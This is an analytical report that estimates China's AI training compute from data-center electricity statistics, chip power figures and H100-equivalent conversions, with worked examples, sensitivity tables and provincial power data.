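# Estimating China's AI training compute from electricity and data-center statistics

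## How electricity use and computing capacity relate to AI training

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, run on specialized chips. That number is the model's training compute, and together with data and method it largely determines how capable the model is. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much training compute China could supply in a year. The Chinese government publishes statistics on the electricity use and computing capacity of the country's data centers, but not on training, and Chinese AI companies seldom disclose how much compute they used to train a model. Outsiders have to estimate China's training compute from observable evidence, such as power consumption, buildings and chip shipments.

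Even the few disclosures need interpreting. The demand-side half of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, had one detailed figure, the chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, and raised it by 50%. It argues that a low number supports a laboratory's reputation for efficiency and makes its need for chips look smaller to the officials who control exports. The factor of 1.5 is based on this judgment about motives rather than on any measurement.

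Those officials have the most obvious reason to want an answer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip from December 2025 and has lately moved to restrict Chinese access to rented American chips, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026). Whether these measures work depends on how much compute China has despite them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that Representative John Moolenaar suggested capping China's total AI compute at 10 percent of American capacity, a limit that would have required a direct estimate of China's total. His later bill ties the limit to the performance of the best chips China can make at scale, which is easier to observe.

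Forecasters also rely on total compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected America to keep a modest lead because it assumed that a centralized Chinese project would use 10 percent of the world's compute and the leading American one 15 to 20 percent. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow its AI development because it has about nine times China's compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which makes the ratio closer to seven. These figures all cover total compute, but anyone checking an international agreement that limits training would need to know how much compute was used for training in particular places and months.

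### Chips, speeds and number formats

AI chips, which perform many multiplications and additions at once, can be used for both training and inference. In training, thousands of chips run together for weeks or months to set a model's internal numbers. In inference, chips run the finished model to answer users' requests. Both use electricity, and a meter reading doesn't show how much went to each. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, as part of a project meant to reach a gigawatt. According to the report, DeepSeek intended to use the chips for inference and had no current plans to train on them. Someone who knew only the site's power consumption could easily mistake it for one of the largest training clusters in China.

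A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait for data. It depends on the number format, such as FP32, FP16 or FP8, which use 32, 16 and 8 bits per number. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, and on the matrix units of modern AI chips, halving the length roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8.

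Chinese statistics give computing capacity in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second, which are hard to interpret without knowing the number format. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) puts China's capacity in June 2025 at 788 EFLOPS in FP16, while *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the national target for that year as 300 EFLOPS in FP32. The difference in format accounts for a factor of about two, and the two totals may not cover the same machines, so these figures don't show that China more than doubled its target.

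Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. It chose 8 bits because, to its knowledge, most of the largest training runs use that format. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 H100e and Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5.

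The H100e unit does not account for how fast a chip reads data from memory or exchanges it with other chips, and slowness in either can leave the arithmetic units idle. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 H100e, yet the supply-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* rates it as arguably better than the H100 at serving users. Two countries with the same H100e total could therefore differ widely in what they can train, especially if one has many weak chips spread across many sites.

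### Power, energy and overhead

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts. A data center that draws one megawatt (MW) continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 megawatt-hours of energy. Electricity statistics record energy, while permits and satellite images show capacity, the most power a site could draw at any moment. Average draw is below capacity because chips sit idle at times and equipment needs maintenance. Epoch AI puts the average for AI data centers at 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

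Only part of a data center's power reaches the chips. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by its IT power. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more. For sites at full load, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 if a very large cloud company runs them and 1.4 otherwise.

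IT power also includes overhead beyond the AI chips. A B200 chip is rated at 1,000 watts. By Epoch AI's factors, the rest of the server, including ordinary processors and internal links, brings the total to 1,530 watts. Switches and other equipment between servers raise it to about 1,740 watts, and cooling and losses at a PUE of 1.4 raise it to about 2,440. The chip accounts for about 41 percent of the site's power draw.

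### From kilowatt-hours to training operations

These quantities link up into one formula:

**Training operations per year = E ÷ (8,760 × PUE) × a ÷ p × t × v × 31.5 million**

E is the electricity used in a year, in kilowatt-hours. Dividing it by 8,760 hours gives average power, and dividing that by PUE gives average IT power. Multiplying by a, the share of IT power that goes to AI servers and their networks, and dividing by p, the IT power needed per H100e in kilowatts, gives the number of H100e. The factor t is the share of chip time spent on training, v is the number of operations per second that one H100e achieves in practice, and 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year.

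Analysts usually calculate p from a chip's rated power, which, as Epoch AI points out, is a maximum rather than the chip's everyday consumption. Dividing average power by maximum power per chip gives the number of chips that the electricity could run at full power, which is lower than the number installed. This is the right number for estimating work done if t is a share of working time. An analyst who instead takes t as a share of all the hours in the year deducts the idle hours twice.

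The formula's inputs become less reliable from first to last. China publishes a national figure for E, about 170 terawatt-hours a year, which covers data centers of every kind. It excludes the electricity used by chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to China. PUE is an estimate, but engineering constraints keep it within a narrow range. The AI share, a, is much less certain because the national total includes ordinary cloud, storage and telecom facilities. The value of p depends on chip speed and rated power, which manufacturers publish for most chips, and on overheads and the mix of chips in use, which analysts estimate.

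The last two factors are largely guesswork. No Chinese source gives a national figure for t. ChinaTalk assumed that training clusters run for about four months a year and are 80 percent busy during that time, which comes to 2,336 working hours per chip. American practice is only a loose guide. In ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim observed that even American companies had spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models.

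Some measurements of v exist for single operations on single chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites benchmarks in which the H100 reached 70 to 75 percent of its 16-bit peak when multiplying large matrices. It also cites a DeepSeek test that put the Ascend 910C at about 60 percent of the H100's performance, and concludes that Huawei's chip reaches about 80 percent of its own peak. This calculation assumes that DeepSeek was comparing the Ascend with the H100's peak. If DeepSeek was comparing it with what an H100 actually achieves, the Ascend reaches less than 60 percent of its own peak. Whole training runs reach a lower share of peak than such tests because the chips spend time waiting for one another.

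### An invented 100 MW site

Suppose a data center has a capacity of 100 MW and draws 70 MW on average, which comes to 613 million kilowatt-hours a year. With a PUE of 1.4, average IT power is 50 MW. If AI servers and their networks take 80 percent of that, they draw 40 MW. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, which gives about 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per H100e. The site's electricity could run about 31,000 H100e at full power, although about 44,000 would be installed. If training takes 30 percent of the working time and the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, the site performs about 2.3 × 10²⁶ training operations in the year.

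That is about 81 million H100e-hours of training. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3, on chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so this one medium-sized site could supply the compute for about 29 such runs. A single run of that size would be too small to notice in any national electricity total.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

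| Assumption changed | Training operations per year (× 10²⁶) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 |
| Average draw is 100 MW, not 70 MW | 3.3 |
| PUE is 1.2, not 1.4 | 2.7 |
| AI servers take 40% of IT power, not 80% | 1.2 |
| AI servers take all of the IT power | 2.9 |
| Chips are Nvidia B200s, at 0.7 kW per H100e | 4.3 |
| Chips are Huawei Ascend 910Cs, at 1.6 kW per H100e | 1.9 |
| Training takes 10% of working time, not 30% | 0.8 |
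| Training takes 60% of working time | 4.6 |
| Chips achieve 25% of peak speed, not 40% | 1.4 |
| Chips achieve 50% of peak speed | 2.9 |

The training share alone can change the estimate sixfold, and it is the factor outsiders know least about. PUE, which engineers know best, has little effect. With electricity use held fixed, taking the least favorable value in every row gives 2 × 10²⁵ operations and taking the most favorable gives 1.6 × 10²⁷, an eightyfold range that a perfectly accurate electricity figure would not narrow. Nobody would defend all the extremes at once, however, and an analyst can often narrow the middle factors for a real site by finding out which chips it holds.

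### Why Huawei chips need more power

The gap between the two chip rows matters particularly for China because its companies are turning to domestic chips. Part of the gap comes from the chips themselves. The Ascend 910C and the H100 are both rated at 700 watts, but the Ascend's peak FP16 speed is 752 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100. The B200 reaches 2,250 trillion on 1,000 watts. Huawei depends on an older, 7-nanometer manufacturing process and has no access to the denser processes Nvidia uses, which reduce the energy needed per operation. The rest of the gap comes from networking, since matching the same total speed with slower chips takes more chips and so more connections. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a Huawei system that joins 384 Ascends across 16 racks, four of which hold only switches, using 6,912 power-consuming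 optical transceivers. It delivers almost twice the speed of Nvidia's 72-chip rack for 4.1 times the power, or about 2.5 times as much energy per operation. The figure for a real site can be higher than the 1.6 kilowatts in the table. It is about 2.1 kilowatts of IT capacity per H100e in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which treats about a quarter of the rack space as empty. As Ascends make up more of the Chinese stock, electricity use will tend to rise faster than compute, and an analyst who keeps p at Nvidia's level will overestimate how much compute the extra power supports.

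Each kind of evidence informs a different part of the formula. National and provincial electricity data supply E, and satellite images give the IT capacity of individual sites. Estimates based on official capacity figures or chip counts start from the installed hardware, so they don't need the power terms. Utilization reports and workload counts help show how much of that hardware is in use and for what.

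## National statistics on data-center electricity use

China's National Energy Administration, which oversees the power sector, publishes two figures that could serve as E, the electricity term in the formula. One is an annual total for all computing centers, which was 170 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025. The other is a monthly figure for a narrower category, internet data services, which was 9.9 TWh in October 2026. The annual total for 2025 is more than twice the sum of that year's monthly figures. Neither series separates AI from other computing.

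### The annual total

Wang (2026), in *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群*, an article in the state newspaper People's Daily, traces the 170 TWh to the Administration's first yearly report on AI and energy, published in May 2026. Liao (2026), in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, reports that officials presented the figure at a conference in Shenzhen that month and put it at 1.6 percent of national electricity use. That share is consistent with the national total of 10,368 TWh in Huanqiu's *年用电量首超10万亿度 展现中国经济发展活力* (2026). Wang and Liao both report that China had built 42 clusters of roughly ten thousand AI chips or more, and that the hub nodes accounted for most of the growth in electricity use.

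Growth in total consumption is harder to establish because official figures from different years don't form a consistent series. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) quotes government figures of 77 TWh for 2022 and 150 to 200 TWh for 2025. A 2025 total of 170 TWh, within that range, would mean growth of about 30 percent a year. But Ye also cites a 2021 report by the state-owned China Daily, posted on the State Council's website, that put consumption in 2020 at 200 TWh. Consumption almost certainly did not fall by more than half during two years of rapid building, so the older figure either covered more kinds of facility or was wrong.

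### The monthly series

The monthly series uses the same label throughout. Xinhua's *China's Power Use Rises as AI, High-tech Industries Drive Demand* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, and China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026) gives the July figure. Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors* (2026) covers September, and its *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) covers October. Each release includes year-on-year growth, so dividing each 2026 figure by one plus its growth rate gives the figure for the same period of 2025.

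| Period | 2026 (TWh) | Growth on a year earlier | Implied 2025 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 49.4 | 44% | 34.3 |
| July | 9.9 | 40.1% | 7.1 |
| September | 9.8 | 35.4% | 7.2 |
| October | 9.9 | 34.7% | 7.3 |

The series came to about 78 TWh in 2025, or 46 percent of the Administration's annual total, if August matched September and November and December were slightly above October. An official of the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, told Xinhua that consumption in the first half of 2026 was close to the total for all of 2024. So the 2024 total was probably a little over 50 TWh, and consumption probably grew by about half in 2025.

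The gap between 78 and 170 probably comes from how China classifies industries under its national standard, GB/T 4754-2017. The official classification of the digital economy, *数字经济及其核心产业统计分类（2021）* (2021), builds on that standard and follows its principle of homogeneity, which groups units by the kind of activity they carry out. Internet data services is the standard's class for businesses that provide cloud computing, online storage and data processing, whereas "computing center" describes a building by what it contains. A data center that belongs to a telephone company can therefore fall under telecommunications, a bank's under finance and a ministry's under public administration. Their electricity would then count toward the annual total but not the monthly series.

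This category probably includes some AI facilities and excludes others. A company that rents out AI chips by the hour is selling a cloud service and should count. A cluster that a telecom operator runs, or that a carmaker uses to develop driving software, may count under its owner's main business. The monthly series therefore can't serve as a proxy for AI's electricity use, even though AI has surely driven much of its growth.

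The monthly figure for electricity use by internet data services is useful mainly because it comes out within weeks. Consumption hardly changed between July and October 2026, at just under 10 TWh a month, though some growth may be hidden because cooling takes less power in October than in July. Xinhua reports that the official figure for China's "smart computing power" rose 146 percent in the year to September, while the electricity use of internet data services in that month rose 35 percent. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour, which accounts for part of the difference. Much of the new capacity may also have been idle, or in facilities that the category leaves out, and the electricity figures alone can't show which.

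### Outside estimates

Estimates of the electricity consumption of China's data centers from outside the Chinese government range from 100 to 200 TWh. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated about 100 TWh for 2024, a quarter of the world total, according to Ye. Caixin's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid* (2025) reports a forecast by an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF of 400 TWh by 2035, around four times the 2024 level, which implies about 100 TWh for 2024. However, the same article puts 2024 consumption at 140 TWh. The investment bank Goldman Sachs gave the highest estimate, 200 TWh in early 2025.

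The consultancy Rystad Energy bases its estimate on data-center buildings. Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, count 32 gigawatts (GW) of installed capacity at the end of 2025 and put data centers at 1.2 percent of national power demand, or roughly 122 TWh. Running 32 GW continuously for a year would take 280 TWh, so their figures imply that data centers drew about 44 percent of their capacity on average. Any estimate that starts from capacity has to assume such a percentage, and raising it from 44 to 61 percent would turn Rystad's total into the Administration's 170 TWh. Both percentages use year-end capacity, some of which opened during the year and did not run for all of it.

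The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh* forecasts that data centers' electricity consumption will quadruple by 2030, which implies a present level of about 190 TWh. It also forecasts that their share of national consumption will triple to 6 percent, which implies about 2 percent now. Differences in such shares are poor evidence that sources disagree about data-center consumption, because sources use different national totals. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* gives China's net demand in 2025 as just over 9,500 TWh, while the official figure is 10,368 TWh. Data-center consumption of 170 TWh would be 1.8 percent of the IEA total and 1.6 percent of the official one.

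Part of the spread disappears when the estimates refer to the same year. The IEA thought Chinese consumption could double between 2024 and 2027, which at a constant growth rate would put 2025 at about 126 TWh, close to Rystad's 122. Caixin's 140 TWh for 2024 is about 40 percent above the IEA's figure for that year, and the Administration's 170 TWh for 2025 is about 40 percent above Rystad's. The similar gap in both years suggests a difference in scope. The official total may include small server rooms and telecom sites that the other estimates leave out.

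Estimates of data-center electricity use can differ greatly depending on which facilities they count. Grama (2025), writing for S&P Global, notes that data-center demand typically includes facilities that companies run for themselves and those that mine cryptocurrency. On that basis, S&P's low case has North America alone using more than 386 TWh in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a total of only 485 TWh for the whole world that year.

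The best starting point for estimating China's AI compute is 170 TWh, because the Administration supervises the companies that read the meters. An analyst who uses this figure also needs an AI share that matches its scope, since the share AI can account for shrinks as a total includes more server rooms and telephone exchanges.

### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasts for 2030 differ by about a factor of three. The lowest in the table is from the IEA's 2025 report, which expected Chinese consumption to grow by 170 percent, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*. The highest is the Administration's forecast, reported by Liao. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, quotes a scenario in which AI use grows very rapidly and consumption passes 700 TWh.

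| Forecast | Starting level (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Implied growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, in PV Tech | about 100 (2024) | about 270 | 18% |
| Rystad, in Selvaraju and colleagues | about 122 (2025) | 289 | 19% |
| Earlier government figures, in Ye | 150 to 200 (2025) | 400 | 15 to 22% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Ye | 200 (early 2025) | almost 600 | about 24% |
| AI-boom scenario, in Dagong Credit | not given | over 700 | not given |
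| Wood Mackenzie | about 190 | 774 | 32% |
| National Energy Administration, in Liao | 170 (2025) | 800 | 36% |

Disagreement about the present explains less than half of this spread. The rest comes from the growth rate, where the forecasters are measuring different things. Selvaraju and colleagues include only announced projects and expect more to follow, so 289 TWh is closer to a lower bound than to a best guess. The Administration has to make sure that there is enough power, so forecasting too little is worse for it than forecasting too much. Forecasts have also changed quickly. TechRadar's *China's data centres will reportedly use more power than South Korea* reports that Wood Mackenzie's forecast for 2030 was 479 TWh a year earlier. The government's figure doubled from 400 to 800 TWh between Ye's article in April 2025 and the Shenzhen conference in May 2026.

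The high forecasts are hard to reconcile with other projections. Consuming 800 TWh in a year means an average draw of 91 GW, about 50 percent more than the 60 GW of capacity that Selvaraju and colleagues expect in 2030. That consumption would also be 84 percent of the 950 TWh that the IEA projects for all the world's data centers.

Another check is to compare growth in 2026 with the Administration's forecast that data centers will add more than 100 TWh a year on average up to 2030. If the monthly series for internet data services keeps growing at its recent pace of about 40 percent a year, it will reach about 109 TWh in 2026, about 31 TWh more than in 2025. For total data-center consumption to grow by 100 TWh in 2026, facilities outside that category would have to increase their use by about 75 percent, from 92 to 161 TWh. If they also grow by 40 percent, the total will rise by about 68 TWh,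 and growth in later years will have to be above the forecast average to compensate.

Converting these electricity forecasts into future compute means assuming a chip supply without estimating it. Growth from 170 to 800 TWh would add 51 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4. If all of that went to AI at 2 kilowatts per H100e, it would run more than 25 million H100e, which China would have to make or buy.

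### From 170 TWh to a number of chips

The conversion for 2025 takes four steps:

1. Dividing 170 billion kilowatt-hours by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 19.4 GW.
2. Dividing by a PUE of 1.4 leaves 13.9 GW of IT power. The Chinese average was 1.48 at the end of 2023, according to Ye, and the government wanted it below 1.5 by the end of 2025, so 1.4 allows for some improvement.
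3. If AI servers and their networks take 10 to 40 percent of the IT power, they draw 1.4 to 5.5 GW.
4. At 2 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, that is enough to run roughly 0.7 to 2.8 million H100e.

Two kilowatts per H100e is more than an H100 itself needs because China's stock includes many less efficient chips. The extreme case is Nvidia's H20, which is rated at 400 watts per chip but needs almost 5 kilowatts per H100e, including Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the server.

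That range assumes the chips run at full power. If working chips average 70 percent of their maximum draw, the number installed and in service is between 1.0 and 4.0 million.

Changing one input at a time from a middle case shows which input matters most. The middle case assumes an AI share of 25 percent, which gives 1.7 million H100e.

| Input | Range | H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 122 to 194 TWh | 1.2 to 2.0 |
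| PUE | 1.5 to 1.25 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| AI share of IT power | 10 to 40% | 0.7 to 2.8 |
| IT power per H100e | 2.5 to 1.5 kW | 1.4 to 2.3 |

Uncertainty in the AI share changes the result by a factor of four. The electricity total and the power per H100e each change it by a factor of about 1.6, and PUE by 1.2. If the four errors are independent and each range is equally likely to contain the true value, the AI share accounts for about four fifths of the total uncertainty (measured as the variance of the logarithm). Settling whether the disputed electricity total is 122 or 194 TWh would therefore barely narrow the estimate.

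### How much of the electricity goes to AI

The closest published figure to an AI share is from Selvaraju and colleagues, who attribute 39 percent of China's installed data-center capacity in 2026 to AI and high-performance computing, rising to 48 percent by 2030. This figure measures capacity rather than electricity use, and new AI facilities may take months to fill. It also includes supercomputers for tasks such as weather forecasting, and the share was presumably lower in 2025.

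The AI share also depends on the scope of the total. Thirty-nine percent of Rystad's 122 TWh is about 48 TWh, which is 28 percent of the Administration's 170 TWh. Applying the 39 percent share to the Administration's total would add almost 20 TWh of AI consumption that neither source supports. With a share of 28 percent, the calculation gives 1.9 million H100e.

Global figures put a rough upper limit on AI's share of data-center electricity. The IEA found that electricity use grew by 17 percent in 2025 across all data centers and by 50 percent in AI-focused ones. Unless other data centers cut their consumption, AI-focused centers can have used no more than 44 percent of the 2025 total. AI's share is probably lower in China than worldwide, because China accounts for about a quarter of the world's data-center electricity use by the IEA's count but only about a tenth of its AI compute by Epoch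 AI's. For the two shares to be equal, China's AI chips would have to use 2.5 times as much power per unit of compute as the world average. This comparison relies on chip counts, however, so it can't serve as an independent check on them.

The 42 large clusters set a lower limit. If each has ten thousand chips and each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its part of the server's power, together they draw about 0.55 GW, or 4 percent of the 13.9 GW. Some clusters are much larger than ten thousand chips, and many smaller ones exist, so the true share must be well above 4 percent. The evidence is consistent with a share anywhere from 10 to 40 percent, though the upper end is hard to reconcile with the wide scope of the official total.

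### Chips that stand idle

Electricity data provide little information about chips that are not in use. At these values, a million H100e running at full power for a year would use about 24.5 TWh, or 14 percent of the national total. If the same chips were idle and their servers drew a fifth of full power, they would use 4.9 TWh, or 3 percent. Chips in a warehouse or in switched-off servers would use no electricity.

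Electricity statistics leave out most idle hardware. This helps when estimating how much computing China did last year, but it is a serious gap when estimating how much China could do next year. A company could put a large idle stock to work within weeks, and last year's electricity figures would barely show that stock.

### The argument from abundant power

Abundant electricity does not by itself imply abundant compute, but a popular argument skips this arithmetic and infers one from the other. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* attributes a version of the argument to Elon Musk, who predicted that China's electricity output would reach three times America's by 2026. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) reports that China used more than twice as much electricity as the United States. China Services Info's *China records historic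 green power shift* puts China's generating capacity at 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, up 16.1 percent, or about 540 GW, in one year. Even if the new plants produced only a tenth of their capacity on average, they would supply almost three times as much electricity as all the country's computing centers use.

China's electricity use grew by about 490 TWh in 2025. At 2 kilowatts per H100e and a PUE of 1.4, that increase could run 20 million H100e, while the top of the range for all the chips operating in the country is 2.8 million. If power is that plentiful, Chinese compute is limited by a shortage of chips, and an analyst can infer very little about the amount of compute from the amount of electricity. If AI compute followed electricity, China would have more than twice as much of it as the United States, whereas Epoch AI's shares give it about a seventh.

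The Strategist answers the argument differently, pointing to badly coordinated construction and to data centers in western China that stand largely empty. This is a weaker reply, because better management could fill the empty centers, and a government that wanted more compute might achieve that. Better management can't make up for a lack of chips that China can neither buy nor produce.

Cheap power helps China in two ways. It makes inefficient chips such as Huawei's tolerable, and according to The Strategist, data centers that use domestic chips have been able to get electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent since November 2025. It also helps China expand quickly. In the United States, the IEA reports, slow grid connections have pushed developers to plan gas-fired plants on their own sites. If Chinese factories began to make far more AI chips, China's grid could probably power them sooner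 than America's could. But this advantage in speed depends on China having the chips. Running 2.8 million H100e at full power for a year takes about 69 TWh, or 0.7 percent of the electricity China already uses.

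## Provincial and grid-company power data

New AI data centers can be easier to detect in regional electricity figures than in the national total, because China has concentrated them in a few areas and in some cities they make up a much larger share of the load. Grid companies and local governments release figures for these places irregularly, and the figures cover different periods and groups of facilities.

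### Who releases the figures

The National Energy Administration publishes growth rates for the hub nodes, the eight regions the government chose for data-center construction. Grid companies hold the meter readings. State Grid serves most of the country through regional subsidiaries such as State Grid Jibei in northern Hebei, and Southern Grid serves Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. Western Inner Mongolia, which has some of the largest AI sites, has its own grid company. City statistics bureaus and data offices also release figures, often while trying to attract investors.

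Most of these figures reach the public through journalists, so their timing depends on the news. Huanqiu reports that Shenzhen's data centers used 273 million kWh from 1 to 27 May 2026, 20.12 percent more than a year earlier. The period stops short of a full month because the figure was part of a story about record electricity demand in southern China that week. Huanqiu also reports that use by Guangdong's 307 data centers rose 18.48 percent from January to April, but doesn't give the amount. In July, Lin (2026) obtained an amount from the province's grid company for *广东算力半年用电猛增21%，全国算力耗电年均新增将超千亿度*, but it covers January to June and 309 data centers.

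Inner Mongolia's electricity index for information transmission, software and IT services reached 204.77 points in the first half of 2026, up 57.21 percent, according to Science and Technology Daily's *新兴产业增势强劲 内蒙古半年电力消费指数同比增长7.51%* (2026). An analyst can't convert these points into kilowatt-hours without knowing the index's base value in kilowatt-hours.

### Figures that include an amount

Two of the largest data-center clusters are in Zhangjiakou, a city in Hebei northwest of Beijing, and Ulanqab, farther west in Inner Mongolia. Beijing Daily's *官厅湖畔崛起算力“超级大脑”* (2026) gives an annual total for Zhangjiakou. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives a half-year total from Ulanqab's statistics bureau, and Lin's *南方电网398家数据中心电量同比增长超两成* (2026) gives one for Southern Grid's whole territory. The table also includes amounts for Guangdong and Shenzhen.

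| Place and category | Period | Electricity (TWh) | Growth on a year earlier | Average draw (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangjiakou, "big-data industry" | 2025 | 9.54 | 55% | 1,089 |
| Ulanqab, internet data services | January to June 2026 | 4.0 | 85% | 921 |
| Guangdong, 309 data centers | January to June 2026 | 5.97 | 21% | 1,375 |
| Southern Grid, sales to 398 data centers | January to October 2026 | 15.7 | 26% | 2,152 |
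| Shenzhen, data centers | 1 to 27 May 2026 | 0.27 | 20% | 421 |

Ulanqab accounted for 8 percent of national electricity use by internet data services in the first half of 2026, and for 12 percent of the growth.

Guangdong's data centers are mostly small, drawing about 4.5 MW each on average. The servers of one cluster of 10,000 H100s would draw about 13 MW at full power. Zhangjiakou's 53 centers averaged about 21 MW. Data centers used roughly 1.4 percent of all electricity in Guangdong in early 2026, close to the national share. They use more than 10 percent in State Grid Jibei's area, which includes Zhangjiakou, according to Wang Zesen, a researcher at the company's institute, in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). He said connecting a project there to a substation of 220 kilovolts or more takes at least three to five years.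 China's large surplus of generating capacity therefore doesn't guarantee quick power at any particular site.

The two southern totals put a rough upper limit on data-center power use in Guizhou, which has its own hub. If Guangdong's data centers kept using about 1 TWh a month after June, those in Southern Grid's other four provinces, including Guizhou, together used about 5.7 TWh in ten months, an average of just under 800 MW.

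Southern Grid's list of data centers also seems narrower than the Administration's. Southern Grid's growth rate implies sales of roughly 15 TWh in 2025, which is 9 percent of the annual total for all computing centers and 19 percent of the monthly series for internet data services. Nine percent looks low for five provinces that include Guangdong, the largest provincial economy in China. The list probably omits many small server rooms that the annual total includes.

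### Growth rates for the hubs

Wang reports that electricity use by computing centers in the eight hubs grew by an average of about 39.5 percent a year over three years. The average was 66.5 percent in the Inner Mongolia hub and 33.3 percent in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub. If these are compound rates, consumption rose 4.6-fold in Inner Mongolia and 2.4-fold in Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei. The rates don't show which hub uses more electricity, because either could have started from a much lower level.

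Other figures put a ceiling on the hubs' electricity use. Lin's article on Guangdong puts national growth in computing centers' electricity use at 18.1 percent in 2025, which means an increase of about 26 TWh. If the hubs grew at their three-year average rate that year and use elsewhere did not fall, they used at most 92 TWh, or 54 percent of the national total, and data centers outside the hubs used at least 46 percent. Internet data services alone also added about 26 TWh in 2025, which suggests that the electricity use of all other computing centers hardly changed.

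Even a modest load can grow quickly. Lin reports that data centers in Shaoguan, the site of Guangdong's hub cluster, used 409 percent more electricity in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Data-center use across the province rose by only 1.04 TWh. Unless use fell elsewhere in Guangdong, Shaoguan's data centers used at most 0.26 TWh in the first half of 2025 and at most 1.3 TWh in the first half of 2026, when their average draw was no more than 300 MW.

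### How reliable the figures are

Electricity figures are considered more reliable than most Chinese local statistics. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party secretary of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that he judged the province's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because its GDP figures were "man-made". Buyer and seller both have a reason to check a metered bill, so a false total is hard to sustain. But those checks only apply to the number of kilowatt-hours. Someone still has to decide which customers count as data centers, and local figures are much less reliable for that classification.

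For example, Beijing Daily attributes Zhangjiakou's 9.543 TWh to the city's "big-data industry", which could include offices and equipment factories, but Zhangjiakou News's *乘“风”而起筑“云”基* (2026) attributes the same amount to the city's computing centers. The latter also ranks Zhangjiakou first among the eight hubs, which is doubtful because the city is only one part of the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub. The comparison may be with single clusters elsewhere.

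Ulanqab's figure, by contrast, may leave out some AI training, because internet data services may exclude telecom operators' sites. Xinhua reports that China Mobile trains its own models on about 20,000 AI chips at one such site near Hohhot, also in Inner Mongolia.

Coverage can also change between releases. Beijing Daily reported in June 2026 that Zhangjiakou had 53 computing centers and 900,000 standard racks. By September, Guo (2026), in *张家口4个算力中心项目获批绿电直连项目*, reported 1.07 million racks in the same number of centers. Operators may have filled more halls at existing sites, or the city may have changed what it counts.

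### From Zhangjiakou's electricity to a number of chips

Zhangjiakou's figure is the best one to convert, since it covers a full year and the local press also gives a PUE.

1. Dividing 9.543 TWh by 8,760 hours gives an average draw of 1,089 MW.
2. Dividing by the PUE of 1.19 that Zhangjiakou News reports leaves 915 MW of IT power.
3. If AI servers and their networks take 20 to 80 percent of that, they draw 183 to 732 MW.
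4. At 5.3 to 1.8 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, that is enough to run between 35,000 and 410,000 H100e at full power.

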